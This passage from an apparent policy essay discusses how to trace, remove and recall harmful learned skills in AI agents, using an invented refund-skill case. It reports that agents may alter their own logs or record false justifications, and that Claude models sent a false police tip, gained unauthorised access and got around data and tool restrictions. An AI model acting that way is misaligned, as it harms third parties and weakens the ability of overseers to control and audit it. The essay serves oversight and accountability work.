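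These results suggest that providers have a reason to keep source experiences even if nothing goes wrong. But Skill-V stores limited evidence for each skill, so an investigator might need an old case it no longer has. The method also depends on a sound measure of success. If success means a high customer rating, a contract that requires the agent to check the refund policy will look too strict whenever an undeserved refund pleases a customer. The refund policy would have to be one of Skill-V's protected constraints, which no revision may change.

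*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on why an agent succeeded or failed. The system divides a run into subtasks and attributes each result to a skill, the agent's exploration, the environment or the signal that judged the result. Only successful subtasks that produce a reusable discovery can change the skill library. If several runs support the same lesson, the system combines them in one edit, so a single change can have many sources.

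Agents using SkillsVote scored 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than agents with no skills, across three models and two coding benchmarks. Both rival methods slightly lowered the scores of the strongest model, GPT-5.5.

SkillsVote might still admit the refund skill, because a top rating looks like success. But it records whether the evidence for a result came from objective feedback or from human preference. If a provider kept that label with each skill, it could later list every skill supported only by ratings and check those first.

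*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps unusually detailed records of how skills are used. The skills are small programs that check an agent's next step and can change it. Each time a skill intervenes, the system saves the action the agent planned, the corrected action, the skill responsible and what happened next. It keeps old versions of skills on disk for audit but never runs them. A history file holds every decision about a proposed skill, with its review score.

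Even these records can miss a skill's influence. Two of the system's twelve coding skills work only through text that the system adds to the agent's instructions at the start of a task. Their log entries show no action, even though the text may affect the whole answer. *SE-GoS* (2026) describes a simpler method, which searches the agent's commands for skill file paths. This finds skills whose files the agent opened or ran, but opening a file does not prove that the agent followed it.

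The system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) traces each skill back to the task that produced it and forward to its later revisions, its retrievals, and the results of the tasks in which agents used it. Agents working with the image editor GIMP retrieved skills for tasks other than those that had produced them. A shared library for 400 retailers would also need to connect each retrieval to an individual customer.

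### Lessons in weights and merged skills

When a model learns something through changes to its weights, there is no separate file to label with an identifier. A provider can record which conversations went into each training run, but not which of them produced a particular habit. For Cursor's coding model, tracing a habit to its source could lead to an enormous collection of user data. Identifying the affected users is easy, because everyone who used that version of the model was exposed to the habit.

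Saved versions can narrow the search. A week of Cursor's five-hour cycles produces about 34 versions. If the last one has a bad habit, the provider can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the start of the habit, and so on, finding the first bad version in at most six rounds. This works only if the habit stays once it has appeared and the tests detect it reliably. It also can't trace a habit to a single version if the habit built up over many cycles.

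When two skills are merged, the record can name both, but it may be impossible to match each sentence in the new skill to one of them. In the system that *SkillGraph* (2026) presents, two skills are candidates for merging if they are connected to mostly the same other skills. A language model then writes one new skill from both.

Repeated merging can also make lineage too broad to be useful. If every skill comes from two others, a skill can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. After enough merges, almost every skill in the library could be a distant descendant of the refund skill. The provider would then do better to use the graph to decide what to test first, and delete only the skills that fail.

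A link in the graph does not prove that one skill caused another's fault. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about their own signals, since a task's result depends on everything the agent did. For *SkillLens*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop or maintain skills. The interviewees had to piece together evidence from different versions, test cases and traces, and one said that connecting a change in a skill to the final result was time-consuming. The researchers built a tool that brings this evidence together, but they regard its links as support for a hypothesis. A provider can test the hypothesis by giving an agent the same requests with and without the suspect skill.

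### Copies on retailers' own machines

In the invented case, the provider could identify the 10 self-hosted retailers from a download record. It could not tell from that record whether they still have the skill, what their agents have done with it or what they have written since.

The provider could offer software that reports this. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a program on the user's side that registers skills and exchanges version data with a cloud service. The service stores the skills' content and version history, and can restore an earlier version. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* describes another option, in which an agent that runs elsewhere sends its traces to Microsoft's monitoring service, where its developer can observe and evaluate it. Both approaches work only if the retailer cooperates, and some retailers host an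 agent themselves because they don't want to share such data.

Hashes require less trust. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a registry that can store only a skill's hash while the file stays on its owner's device. For a recall, the provider could publish the hash of the refund skill, and each retailer's computer could compare it with the hashes of its own files, so retailers would not have to share any skills or conversations.

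A hash search would find the skill at all 10 retailers if none had changed the file. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the search would miss the derived skills at three of them. Those three would need their own lineage records, which their software could search locally, reporting the result as yes or no.

### Can the agent change its own log?

An agent that can write to its own log could delete an embarrassing entry or replace it. It need not intend to deceive anyone, since an agent with instructions to tidy up old files might do the same. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection:

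| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash |
| 3 | A digital signature lets outsiders check the entries |

At level 2, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone changes the record of a refund in March, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in the next entry. An agent that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, separate software should sign the entries with a key that the agent cannot read, or regularly send the latest hash to someone else. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had any protection against unnoticed changes.

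Skills need similar protection. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes preventing an agent from changing a skill during the session that loaded it. If the agent tries, a person must decide whether to allow the change, and a hash-chained log records the attempt, the decision and the hashes before and after. An approved change becomes a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. The log also includes refused attempts, which could show, for example, that an agent keeps trying to loosen its refund policy.

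A secure log can still contain false statements. If the refund agent writes "the parcel never arrived" to justify a payment, a signature proves only that nobody has altered those words. The log should therefore record facts from the tools the agent calls, such as the delivery company's tracking service and the payment system, and keep the agent's own explanation in a separate field.

### What can investigators recover without logs?

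When logs are missing, investigators may still have the agent's answers. Nian and colleagues discuss implicit execution tracing, a method that subtly changes how each agent chooses its words. Someone with the key can later detect the pattern and work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of word fragments.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested this after removing all agent identities from the records. The method named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, about half as often as with intact records. Nian and colleagues report 0% to 4.17% for competing methods. The method therefore recovers some information, but a provider could not base a recall on it alone.

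It would help even less with the refund skill. The provider must add the pattern before the agent writes its answers, and the pattern identifies the agent, not the skill. The provider already knows its support agent approved the refunds. Retailers' payment and delivery records would be more useful, because they show which refunds customers were not owed, whatever happened to the agent's logs. Saved copies of the library from different dates could then show when the skill appeared.

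Logs do not guarantee that investigators can find the step that caused a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in groups of agents. Researchers have probably improved on those methods since, but the result is a reason to record the links between steps directly instead of reconstructing them later.

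### Personal data in source conversations

A support agent learns from conversations with real people, which may contain names, addresses and sometimes details of an illness or a family dispute. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A rule that made providers keep every conversation that contributed to a skill could create a large store of private information, which employees could misuse and attackers could steal. Retailers might also object to a provider keeping their customers' complaints alongside those of their competitors' customers.

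The retailer could keep the conversation and give the provider only its hash and a reference number. During an investigation, the retailer can supply the conversation, and the hash proves that it is the same one the agent learned from. However, anyone who guesses a short, predictable message can confirm the guess by calculating its hash and comparing it with the recorded one. Adding a secret random value before calculating the hash prevents this.

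A hash cannot show what a deleted conversation said. If a retailer deletes its conversations after 30 days and the refund skill causes trouble after 90 days, the provider will know that 14 conversations taught the skill but not what was in them. Retailers could delete most conversations quickly and keep the few that taught a skill for as long as the skill or its descendants remain in use. They could also remove names and addresses before storing them. An investigator who wants to know why the agent gave a refund needs the order date, the policy and the rating, but rarely the customer's name.

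Microsoft's quotations let a reviewer check a lesson without reading hundreds of traces, but they may expose personal details to everyone who can read the explanation. It would be safer to keep quotations in a restricted record than in the skill itself. Nous Research advises leaving quoted conversation out of skills, which fits this arrangement.

Privacy can also be a reason to keep lineage. When a customer asks a company to delete their data, a provider without lineage cannot reliably find the skills that came from it. Li mentions that a library may have to redact a skill it learned from many users. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against storing full conversations centrally, and much weaker against storing hashes, version numbers and the names of the retailers that loaded a skill.

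### Delay and storage

Recording an agent's actions need not slow it down noticeably. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of 1,000 calls. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and a busy provider would need staff to review such calls if each one went to a person for approval.

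These tests did not measure storage, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each of the 120 retailers' agents uses the refund skill 1,000 times a day, and each use record is one kilobyte. A year of records would total about 44 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Full conversations at 50 kilobytes each would total about 2.2 terabytes, or roughly one ordinary hard drive. Both record sizes are assumptions, and traces with images or long documents could be many times larger. For text, the cost of disks is a weak argument against keeping records. Connecting the systems of hundreds of retailers and paying people to review skills would probably cost far more.

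## Can a learned skill be removed once it has spread?

A provider can delete a skill file in seconds, but the behaviour often survives in items derived from it. Good lineage records make most of these easy to find. Removal is least reliable once training has put the skill into a model's weights.

### Disabling, deleting and rolling back skills

A provider that discovers a harmful skill can disable it, so that agents can no longer load it but investigators can still read it. The provider can also delete the skill's file, or roll back a skill, an agent or the whole library to an earlier saved version. Disabling is the safest first step because the provider can easily reverse it if the skill turns out to be harmless.

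Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, measured how much damage derived skills do after the original is deleted. Their agent worked on 50 command-line tasks in five rounds and wrote new skills after each round while able to see its earlier ones. It solved 62.3% of the tasks in the third round but only 50.0% in the fifth, as its library grew from 105 to 179 skills. Deleting eight skills that the researchers had identified as harmful recovered just 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight raised the recovery to 6.7 points, which left 5.6 points unrecovered.

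One harmful skill dealt with conflicts in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The agent had used it to write two more skills, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the first skill, those two remained, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks in a separate test.

With only 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the exact recovery figures are uncertain. Shang and colleagues go too far in calling the damage irreversible. The agent solved 62.3% of the tasks with its third-round library, so restoring a saved copy of that library should recover most of the lost performance. It would also remove the 74 skills added since, some of which are probably useful.

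The main drawback of rollback is that it removes good lessons along with bad ones. If the provider in the invented refund case restored last month's library, every retailer would lose a month of good lessons. *Skill1* (2026) gives an idea of how much performance could drop if an agent lost its whole library. An agent with a skill library completed 97.5% of its tasks, while a version trained without one completed 80.9%. An agent that suddenly lost its library might do even worse, because it would have trained with one.

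Rollback can also restore things deleted for good reason, such as the data of a customer who asked the retailer to erase it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a restored version to respect all later deletions and changes in access rights. Rollback also doesn't reverse what the agent did in the outside world, such as refunds it has already paid.

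Careless deletion can create new problems. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) describes coding agents that lost parts of their working history. When the deletion left fragments of text behind, the agents sometimes mistook them for damage to the project and tried to repair it. When 75% of the material was deleted, one agent's runs became 49% longer if fragments remained, but only 13% longer if a notice marked each deletion. If other skills refer to a deleted skill, the provider should probably leave a notice in its place.

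### Copies in memory

An agent often keeps the same information in several forms, such as a transcript, a summary, an unfinished plan and a cache of the model's calculations on text it has already read. Deleting the memory entry removes only one of these copies.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, gave agents information such as a home address and let them use it in answers, summaries and plans. They then tried several ways to make the agents forget it, in 280 episodes from three sets of tasks. After they deleted the stored record, the information still appeared in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task set, exactly as often as without deletion. Telling the agent to forget seemed to help, but at least one of six differently worded prompts always got the information out.

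Yao and colleagues consider information forgotten only if the agent behaves like a twin that never received it. They describe the agent's state after step t as

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where R_{t−1} is the previous state, o_t is what the agent observes at step t, and F stands for the model and the software around it. If the unwanted information first arrives at step τ, the agent and its twin are identical up to step τ − 1. Every later state may depend on the information. The remedy is to return to the state at step τ − 1 and repeat the remaining T − τ + 1 steps without it, where T is the length of the session. In a 20-step session where the information arrives at step 15, the system repeats six steps.

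This replay needs a record of where the information came in. The replay stopped all the leaks and matched a full reset while recomputing an average of 133 tokens instead of 1,235, a 9.3-fold reduction. Ordinary caching accounts for most of the saving, since a reset that reused the unaffected beginning of the session recomputed only 202 tokens. The rest requires knowing which later steps did not depend on the deleted information, and this may be unknown in a real system.

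One of their tests is especially relevant to skills because it measured what agents did rather than what they said. A user had ruled out one of two similar companies and later withdrew the objection. A twin agent that had never heard the objection avoided that company 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the stored record, the original agent still avoided the company every time. When they removed the original message but kept the summaries and plans made from it, the agent avoided the company 80% of the time. It never mentioned the objection, so a search for the deleted words would not have revealed the problem.

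Replay would be harder for the refund agent. A customer who received an undeserved refund may have thanked the agent, but would probably have argued if it had refused. No log contains that argument, so the provider can't replay the conversation as it would have gone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the model's weights.

### Finding everything that came from a memory

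*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) uses a graph of messages to find what else must be deleted when a user deletes a message. In one example, a user tells a chatbot "I live in Paris" and later deletes that message and the reply to it. Other replies still reveal the location because the chatbot generated them with the first message in its context. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records these links between messages, as a lineage graph does for skills, and deletes a message together with all its descendants.

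Ohrimenko tested this with 100 invented people, each of whom shared ten facts and then asked the system to delete one. Two OpenAI models with ordinary memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts. With DeLLM, both answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% they got right with no memory, and still answered every question about the facts the users had kept.

Deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact worked much worse than DeLLM. To remove as much, it had to delete so many other messages that the model could answer only 25.8% of questions about the facts it should have kept. A provider that deleted every skill mentioning refunds would risk similar damage, and would still miss a skill that offers "compensation".

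The graph can also lead to too much deletion. If the model sees the previous message whenever it replies, deleting one message means deleting everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by showing the model no more than five relevant past messages. In LinEra, a system described by Lin and colleagues, the amount deleted depended on how much conversation each summary covered. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, and 3.8% when each covered four turns. A provider can therefore make later recalls less destructive by having its agents draw each lesson from a small amount of material.

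Another approach is to keep a derived item if something else supports it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces everything that depends on a faulty memory, keeps whatever also has an independent source, and redoes only the steps needed for a correct answer. In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the method corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair, and it kept all the sound memories. But the fault returned in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for a broader repair.

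Some of these relapses may occur because the method disables an unsupported derived memory only if that memory repeats a specific detail of the fault, such as a number, a date or a status. A lesson like "keep unhappy customers happy with a refund" may contain no such detail, so it could easily stay active.

Most of these experiments test whether agents forget facts, not whether they lose skills. The finding that information survives in derived items should also hold for skills, because agents similarly write new skills with old ones in view. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave agents random codes. After the researchers deleted the source message, one model still revealed about two-thirds of the codes. It revealed none after they had also removed or rebuilt every summary made from that message. Such near-perfect results after thorough deletion are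 less likely for skills, because an agent that can't guess a random code can still reinvent a generous refund policy from general knowledge and a few good ratings.

Even a code can be recovered when no complete copy remains. Three models rebuilt one in 62% to 99% of cases from its three parts, stored in separate records, and a public rule for joining them. An agent might similarly rebuild a removed skill by combining a note that refunds please customers with an instruction to keep ratings high.

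### When the skill is in the weights

Some systems deliberately move skills from files into weights. *FailForge* (2026) describes one in which a model solves coding tasks while it can read a skill file. The system then removes the skill's text from the record and trains another model on the remaining actions and reasoning. That model learns the procedure without seeing the file, so deleting the file later has no effect on it. *MDSKILL* (2026) presents an agent that moves its own skills into its weights, after which its older skill files affect its results less. A provider that deleted one of those files and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the skill was harmless.

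A provider can restore a version of the model from before the training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works if the saved version predates the habit, but the model loses everything it has learned since. The provider could then retrain that version without the conversations that taught the habit. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model retrained this way as the standard for judging all other methods. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the provider has to know which conversations to leave out.

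Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from the current model and tries to remove the influence of particular data through further training. One common method minimises

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts the answers in one set of data. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at the answers it should forget, while the second term keeps it good at the rest.

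Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested this method, called gradient difference, and two others. Two small models had learned facts about 200 invented authors and were supposed to forget ten of them. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and method | Authors to forget | Other authors | Authors to forget, with memory added |
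|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 27.0 | 34.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 19.1 | 30.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 |

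For both models, the method that removed the most also did the most damage to what the model should have kept. Adding an external memory raised the scores for the supposedly forgotten authors in five of six cases. The memory may have given the facts back, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the memory contained them. If it did not, the extra text may simply have helped the models answer in the expected style.

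Lin and colleagues also gave the models a search tool. With the tool, scores fell for both groups of authors, and Qwen3-8B often gave no answer. This experiment does not show an agent looking up a fact that its model had forgotten, although an agent could in principle do so.

Other methods do less damage. Xu and colleagues review one called ReGLU, which lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity to 35.1%, while the model kept at least 95% of its general ability. Guessing would give 25%, so some of the knowledge probably remained.

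These tests also concern facts. ToolDelete, another method in the survey, is closer to a skill recall because it makes a model lose the ability to use a particular tool. It trains the model on answers that don't use the tool, along with examples that preserve its other abilities. In tests, the model became worse at using the deleted tool. But a tendency to overpay unhappy customers lacks the name and clear boundary that a tool has, and it is mixed up with ordinary politeness. For such habits, restoring an earlier version of the model is currently more dependable.

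### Removing the refund skill

In the invented case, the harmful skill is a file that 120 retailers have loaded. The provider should first disable, on its own servers, the skill and everything derived from it, then restore whatever passes its tests. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a similar precaution in a product called Zep Agent Skills. If someone deletes a record that a skill depends on, the product removes the skill from search until someone repairs it.

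The count of clean retailers would then rise in stages:

| Action | Retailers with no known copy or harmful derived skill | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deletes only the named skill from hosted agents | 83 | 69% |
| It also deletes the derived skills there | 110 | 92% |
| All 10 self-hosted retailers delete the named skill | 117 | 98% |
| The last three also delete their derived skills | 120 | 100% |

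The provider controls only the first two stages. The other two depend on the self-hosted retailers.

These figures count only files, so an agent at a "clean" retailer may still have old conversations in its memory that show undeserved refunds followed by top ratings. The provider should remove or correct those records too, or the agent may write the skill again.

### How to tell whether the recall worked

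The best evidence of whether the skill has been removed is how the agents handle test refund requests. Before deleting anything, the provider should save a copy of each affected agent and test it. If the agent doesn't make the mistake in this first test, a good result after the deletion is only weak evidence that the deletion worked. The provider should judge the outcome from the payment system, since an agent may describe a refund as something else.

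A low error count in a small sample doesn't show that the error rate is low. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 correct refusals and no errors, the rate could therefore still be about 3%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tests. The provider would need about 300 tests for each of the 30 retailers with derived skills.

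A repaired agent should have the same error rate as an agent that never learned the skill, which may not be zero. The provider could build this comparison agent from the library saved before the harmful version, plus later skills with no link to it. If the comparison agent wrongly grants 2% of refunds and the repaired agent wrongly grants 10%, some of the skill's effect remains. If the repaired agent wrongly grants only 2% but also refuses many refunds that customers are owed, the repair has gone too far.

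Removing skills one at a time can hide their effects. *R²Orch* (2026) gives the example of two skills that each enable an agent to do the same task, so the agent fails only when both are removed. Similarly, if two skills each cause undeserved refunds, deleting one will seem to have no effect. The provider can avoid this problem by giving a clean agent each suspect skill separately, then testing the repaired agent with all of them removed.

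Xu and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for unlearning, which would also suit a skill recall:

| Evidence | What to check in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Whether the agent still grants refunds that are not owed |
| Specificity | Whether it handles unrelated matters, such as exchanges, as before |
| Utility | Whether it still grants refunds that are owed |
| Robustness | Whether the habit returns when a customer pleads or threatens a bad review |
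| Persistence | Whether the agent still refuses correctly weeks later |
| Completeness | Whether the provider has checked every retailer, memory and copy |

Whether a removal lasts matters most for an agent that keeps learning. If customers still give top ratings for undeserved refunds, the agent can relearn the habit even after a perfect deletion. A single test the day after a recall could easily miss a relapse, since the habit took more than 50 rounds to appear in the simulation by Shao and colleagues. The provider should repeat the tests as long as the agent learns from ratings, and change the feedback so that a refund against the shop's policy no longer counts as a success.

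The provider can also block the old skill from returning. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any new memory whose hash matches that of the deleted text. Such a filter would stop a self-hosted agent from uploading its old copy of the refund skill, but not a reworded version. To catch a reworded version, the provider would have to run the refund tests on every new skill before adding it to the library.

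## Which duties should fall on whom?

In the invented refund case, the provider understands the agent best and can disable the harmful skill at the 110 retailers it hosts. At the other 10, only the retailer can remove the skill, and probably nobody there knows how to test an agent. A recall rule has to work in both situations, so it must take into account who can carry out each duty.

### Knowledge without control, control without knowledge

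The companies that build leading AI models now usually know the most about them and decide how they behave, which makes those companies an obvious target for regulation. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that learning after release could separate knowledge from control, because users would gain some control over what a model becomes without gaining the skill to test it.

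Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, gives an example in which a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and over time an insurance salesperson unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally. The salesperson caused the change but could hardly have spotted it. The developer, which could have, no longer controlled the model, and the software company knew the industry's particular risks. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable.

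The refund case is easier because the provider admits each skill to the shared library and hosts most of the agents. Wilf-Townsend's problem arises mainly at the 10 retailers that host their own agents. The provider could give them a test and instructions for removing the skill, and each retailer could run the test and follow the instructions.

The people an agent affects also differ in how much control they have. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their treatment. Similarly, a retailer can refuse to use a support agent or limit what it may do, but the retailer's customers can do neither, so they have a stronger claim to legal protection.

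### Which skills should a recall rule cover?

A rule could cover every learned skill. Nobody would then have to predict which skills are dangerous, and records would already exist when an unexpected fault appeared. But agents write skills with almost no effort, and most are harmless, such as a note to start the database before running tests. If each one needed a safety file and a contact person, companies would produce a mass of paperwork that nobody reads.

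A narrower rule could cover only skills that several customers' agents can load. A fault in such a skill can spread quickly, and the provider already has a natural point at which to check it. But the rule would miss a dangerous skill that exists at only one hospital. A provider could also avoid the rule by giving each customer a separate copy of the library, so the law would have to treat identical copies as shared.

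Most existing AI laws instead concentrate on serious harm. This keeps the burden low, but it misses small losses that add up. Suppose the agents at the 120 retailers each grant ten undeserved €20 refunds a day. No single refund would justify a recall, but together they cost €24,000 a day. A threshold for financial harm should therefore apply to the total across all deployers.

It is also hard to tell from a skill's text how much harm it could do. Nannini and colleagues propose a more practical approach, in which providers begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They propose this because, they argue, an agent's legal duties depend much less on its internal design than on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

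With such an inventory, a regulator could require more of agents that make payments, delete data or decide who gets a job. This would still miss some dangers, because an agent can cause trouble through an ordinary web form. The most workable rule would probably combine a basic version history for every skill with testing and recall duties for skills that are shared or control high-stakes actions.

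### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an AI model submitted a false murder tip to the police, and the dates of the incident show how different reporting deadlines would have worked. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

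The tip came from a test, and nothing published suggests that a learned skill caused it. But if one had, the provider would face the same questions about whether the incident was serious enough to report, when the deadline began and whom to tell.

Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notice to 7 October, as does Fortune. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

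If Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days had passed since the tip, and the company didn't know about the tip for the first 72. The table applies deadlines from other laws to the remaining nine days. None of these laws clearly covered this incident.

| Deadline after discovery | Last day | Notice on 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, as for US household goods | 29 September | 8 days late |
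| 72 hours, as in New York's AI law | 1 October | 6 days late |
| Five working days, as for US vehicles | 5 October | 2 days late |
| 15 days, as for most serious incidents under the EU's AI Act | 13 October | On time |

Even the 24-hour deadline would have shortened the total delay only from 81 days to 73, because most of the delay came before discovery. A short deadline would still have prevented the nine-day wait after discovery, which is a long time to leave a police force unaware that a tip was false. But a rule whose deadline runs from discovery also needs a duty to look for problems.

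### What should trigger a report?

If companies had to report only serious harm that had already happened, they would not have had to report the false tip. It did little harm because the website happened to treat it as spam. Otherwise, it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

A better trigger is the action itself. A rule could require a provider to report whenever its agent acts without permission on another organisation's system and the action could plausibly cause significant harm. For a learned skill, the trigger could be reliable evidence that the skill makes agents break a deployer's rules on payments, access or decisions about people. The provider would have to report the refund skill once tests confirmed the fault, even if it didn't yet know the total loss.

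The main argument against a broad trigger is that it would produce too many reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access tool. If every shortened link needed its own report, officials could easily overlook a more serious report, such as one about a false tip. Providers could report minor cases together every few months and serious ones individually.

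### A duty to look

Anthropic's experience with earlier incidents shows why one search may not be enough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

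Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as severe as the first four. Providers could search skill records the same way, using a simple filter and then reviewing whatever it flags more closely. A person should check a sample of the results, since a model might overlook mistakes it would make itself.

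These searches also support a two-stage report. Anthropic's first account was incomplete, but if it had waited until it was sure it had found everything, the public would have learned of the first three incidents more than a month later. A provider of learned skills could send affected deployers a short warning within 72 hours and a fuller account within 15 days, and correct both if it finds more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already uses staged reports for security flaws.

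Providers should also keep the essential records for a shared skill for as long as anyone uses the skill or its descendants. The January incident came to light about seven months later, and a company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might have deleted the evidence by then.

### Who may order a recall?

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams made an early case for planning such corrections. They wrote about leading AI models, and their options ranged from restricting particular users or features to taking a whole model offline. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, create rapid-response teams, and agree with business customers in advance that corrections might be necessary.

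Their advice works well for hosted agents but helps less once a deployer has its own copy. It also concerned models rather than separate skills. Lawmakers have since been more willing to require reporting than recall. California and New York require incident reports but not recalls, and the EU's recall power would not cover the refund skill.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for dealing with individual agents, including agent identifiers, shared systems for incident reports and ways to undo an agent's actions. An identifier attached to the Philadelphia tip would have shown the police at once that no witness had written it and whom to contact. But websites might block every agent that identifies itself, which would give people a reason to leave the identifier off. For a skill recall, the identifier would also have to link to a record of which skills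 the agent had loaded.

It makes sense to let the provider decide first whether to recall a skill, because it can disable a hosted skill within minutes and few officials could judge a skill file as quickly. But the provider might keep a faulty skill in use because the skill raises customer ratings or a recall would be embarrassing. A regulator therefore needs the power to order a recall if the provider refuses.

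The regulator could adapt the fast procedure for contaminated food, blocking a skill temporarily with a hearing within two days. A mistaken block would do much less harm than a mistaken food recall, because the provider could restore the skill the same day, whereas recalled lettuce may spoil before it is found to be safe. Reasonable suspicion should be enough for a short block, but permanently deleting a skill should require stronger evidence.

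Deployers should also be able to refuse or disable any shared skill themselves. A retailer that notices undeserved refunds should not have to wait for the provider to agree that the skill is faulty.

### Who must be told?

The provider should directly notify every deployer whose agents have loaded the skill or one derived from it. In the refund case, that means all 120 retailers. The notice should state the skill's version, what it did, when it was active and how to check for losses.

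Sometimes the people who most need to know are not the provider's customers. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and had never asked Claude for anything. If a lending agent learned to reject women more often than men with the same income, the lender should tell the rejected applicants so they can apply again. Customers who got a refund they weren't owed don't need the same protection, though the retailer should tell them if it wants the money back.

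Public notice is more controversial. Anthropic briefed the White House on the incidents that involved US government websites and informed each agency. Its published report did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Secrecy is reasonable while a weakness is unfixed, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's view that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

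A public recall notice could name the agent, the skill and the fault without naming the organisations that suffered losses. If publishing it immediately would help attackers, the regulator could allow a short delay. This would avoid the long secrecy that US law permits for household goods.

### When a recall takes away something useful

A retailer may have reorganised its customer service around a skill that the provider then disables. If the agent starts sending every refund request to a person, customers may wait days for an answer. Derived skills can cause further trouble because they may contain things the agent learned only from that retailer, such as how it handles damaged furniture.

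A rule could require the provider only to make the agent safe. A recall would then cost the provider little, so it would have reason to act quickly. But retailers might resist recalls or keep private copies of useful skills. Full compensation for every interruption would protect retailers better, but a provider that expects large claims may delay a recall until the evidence is overwhelming.

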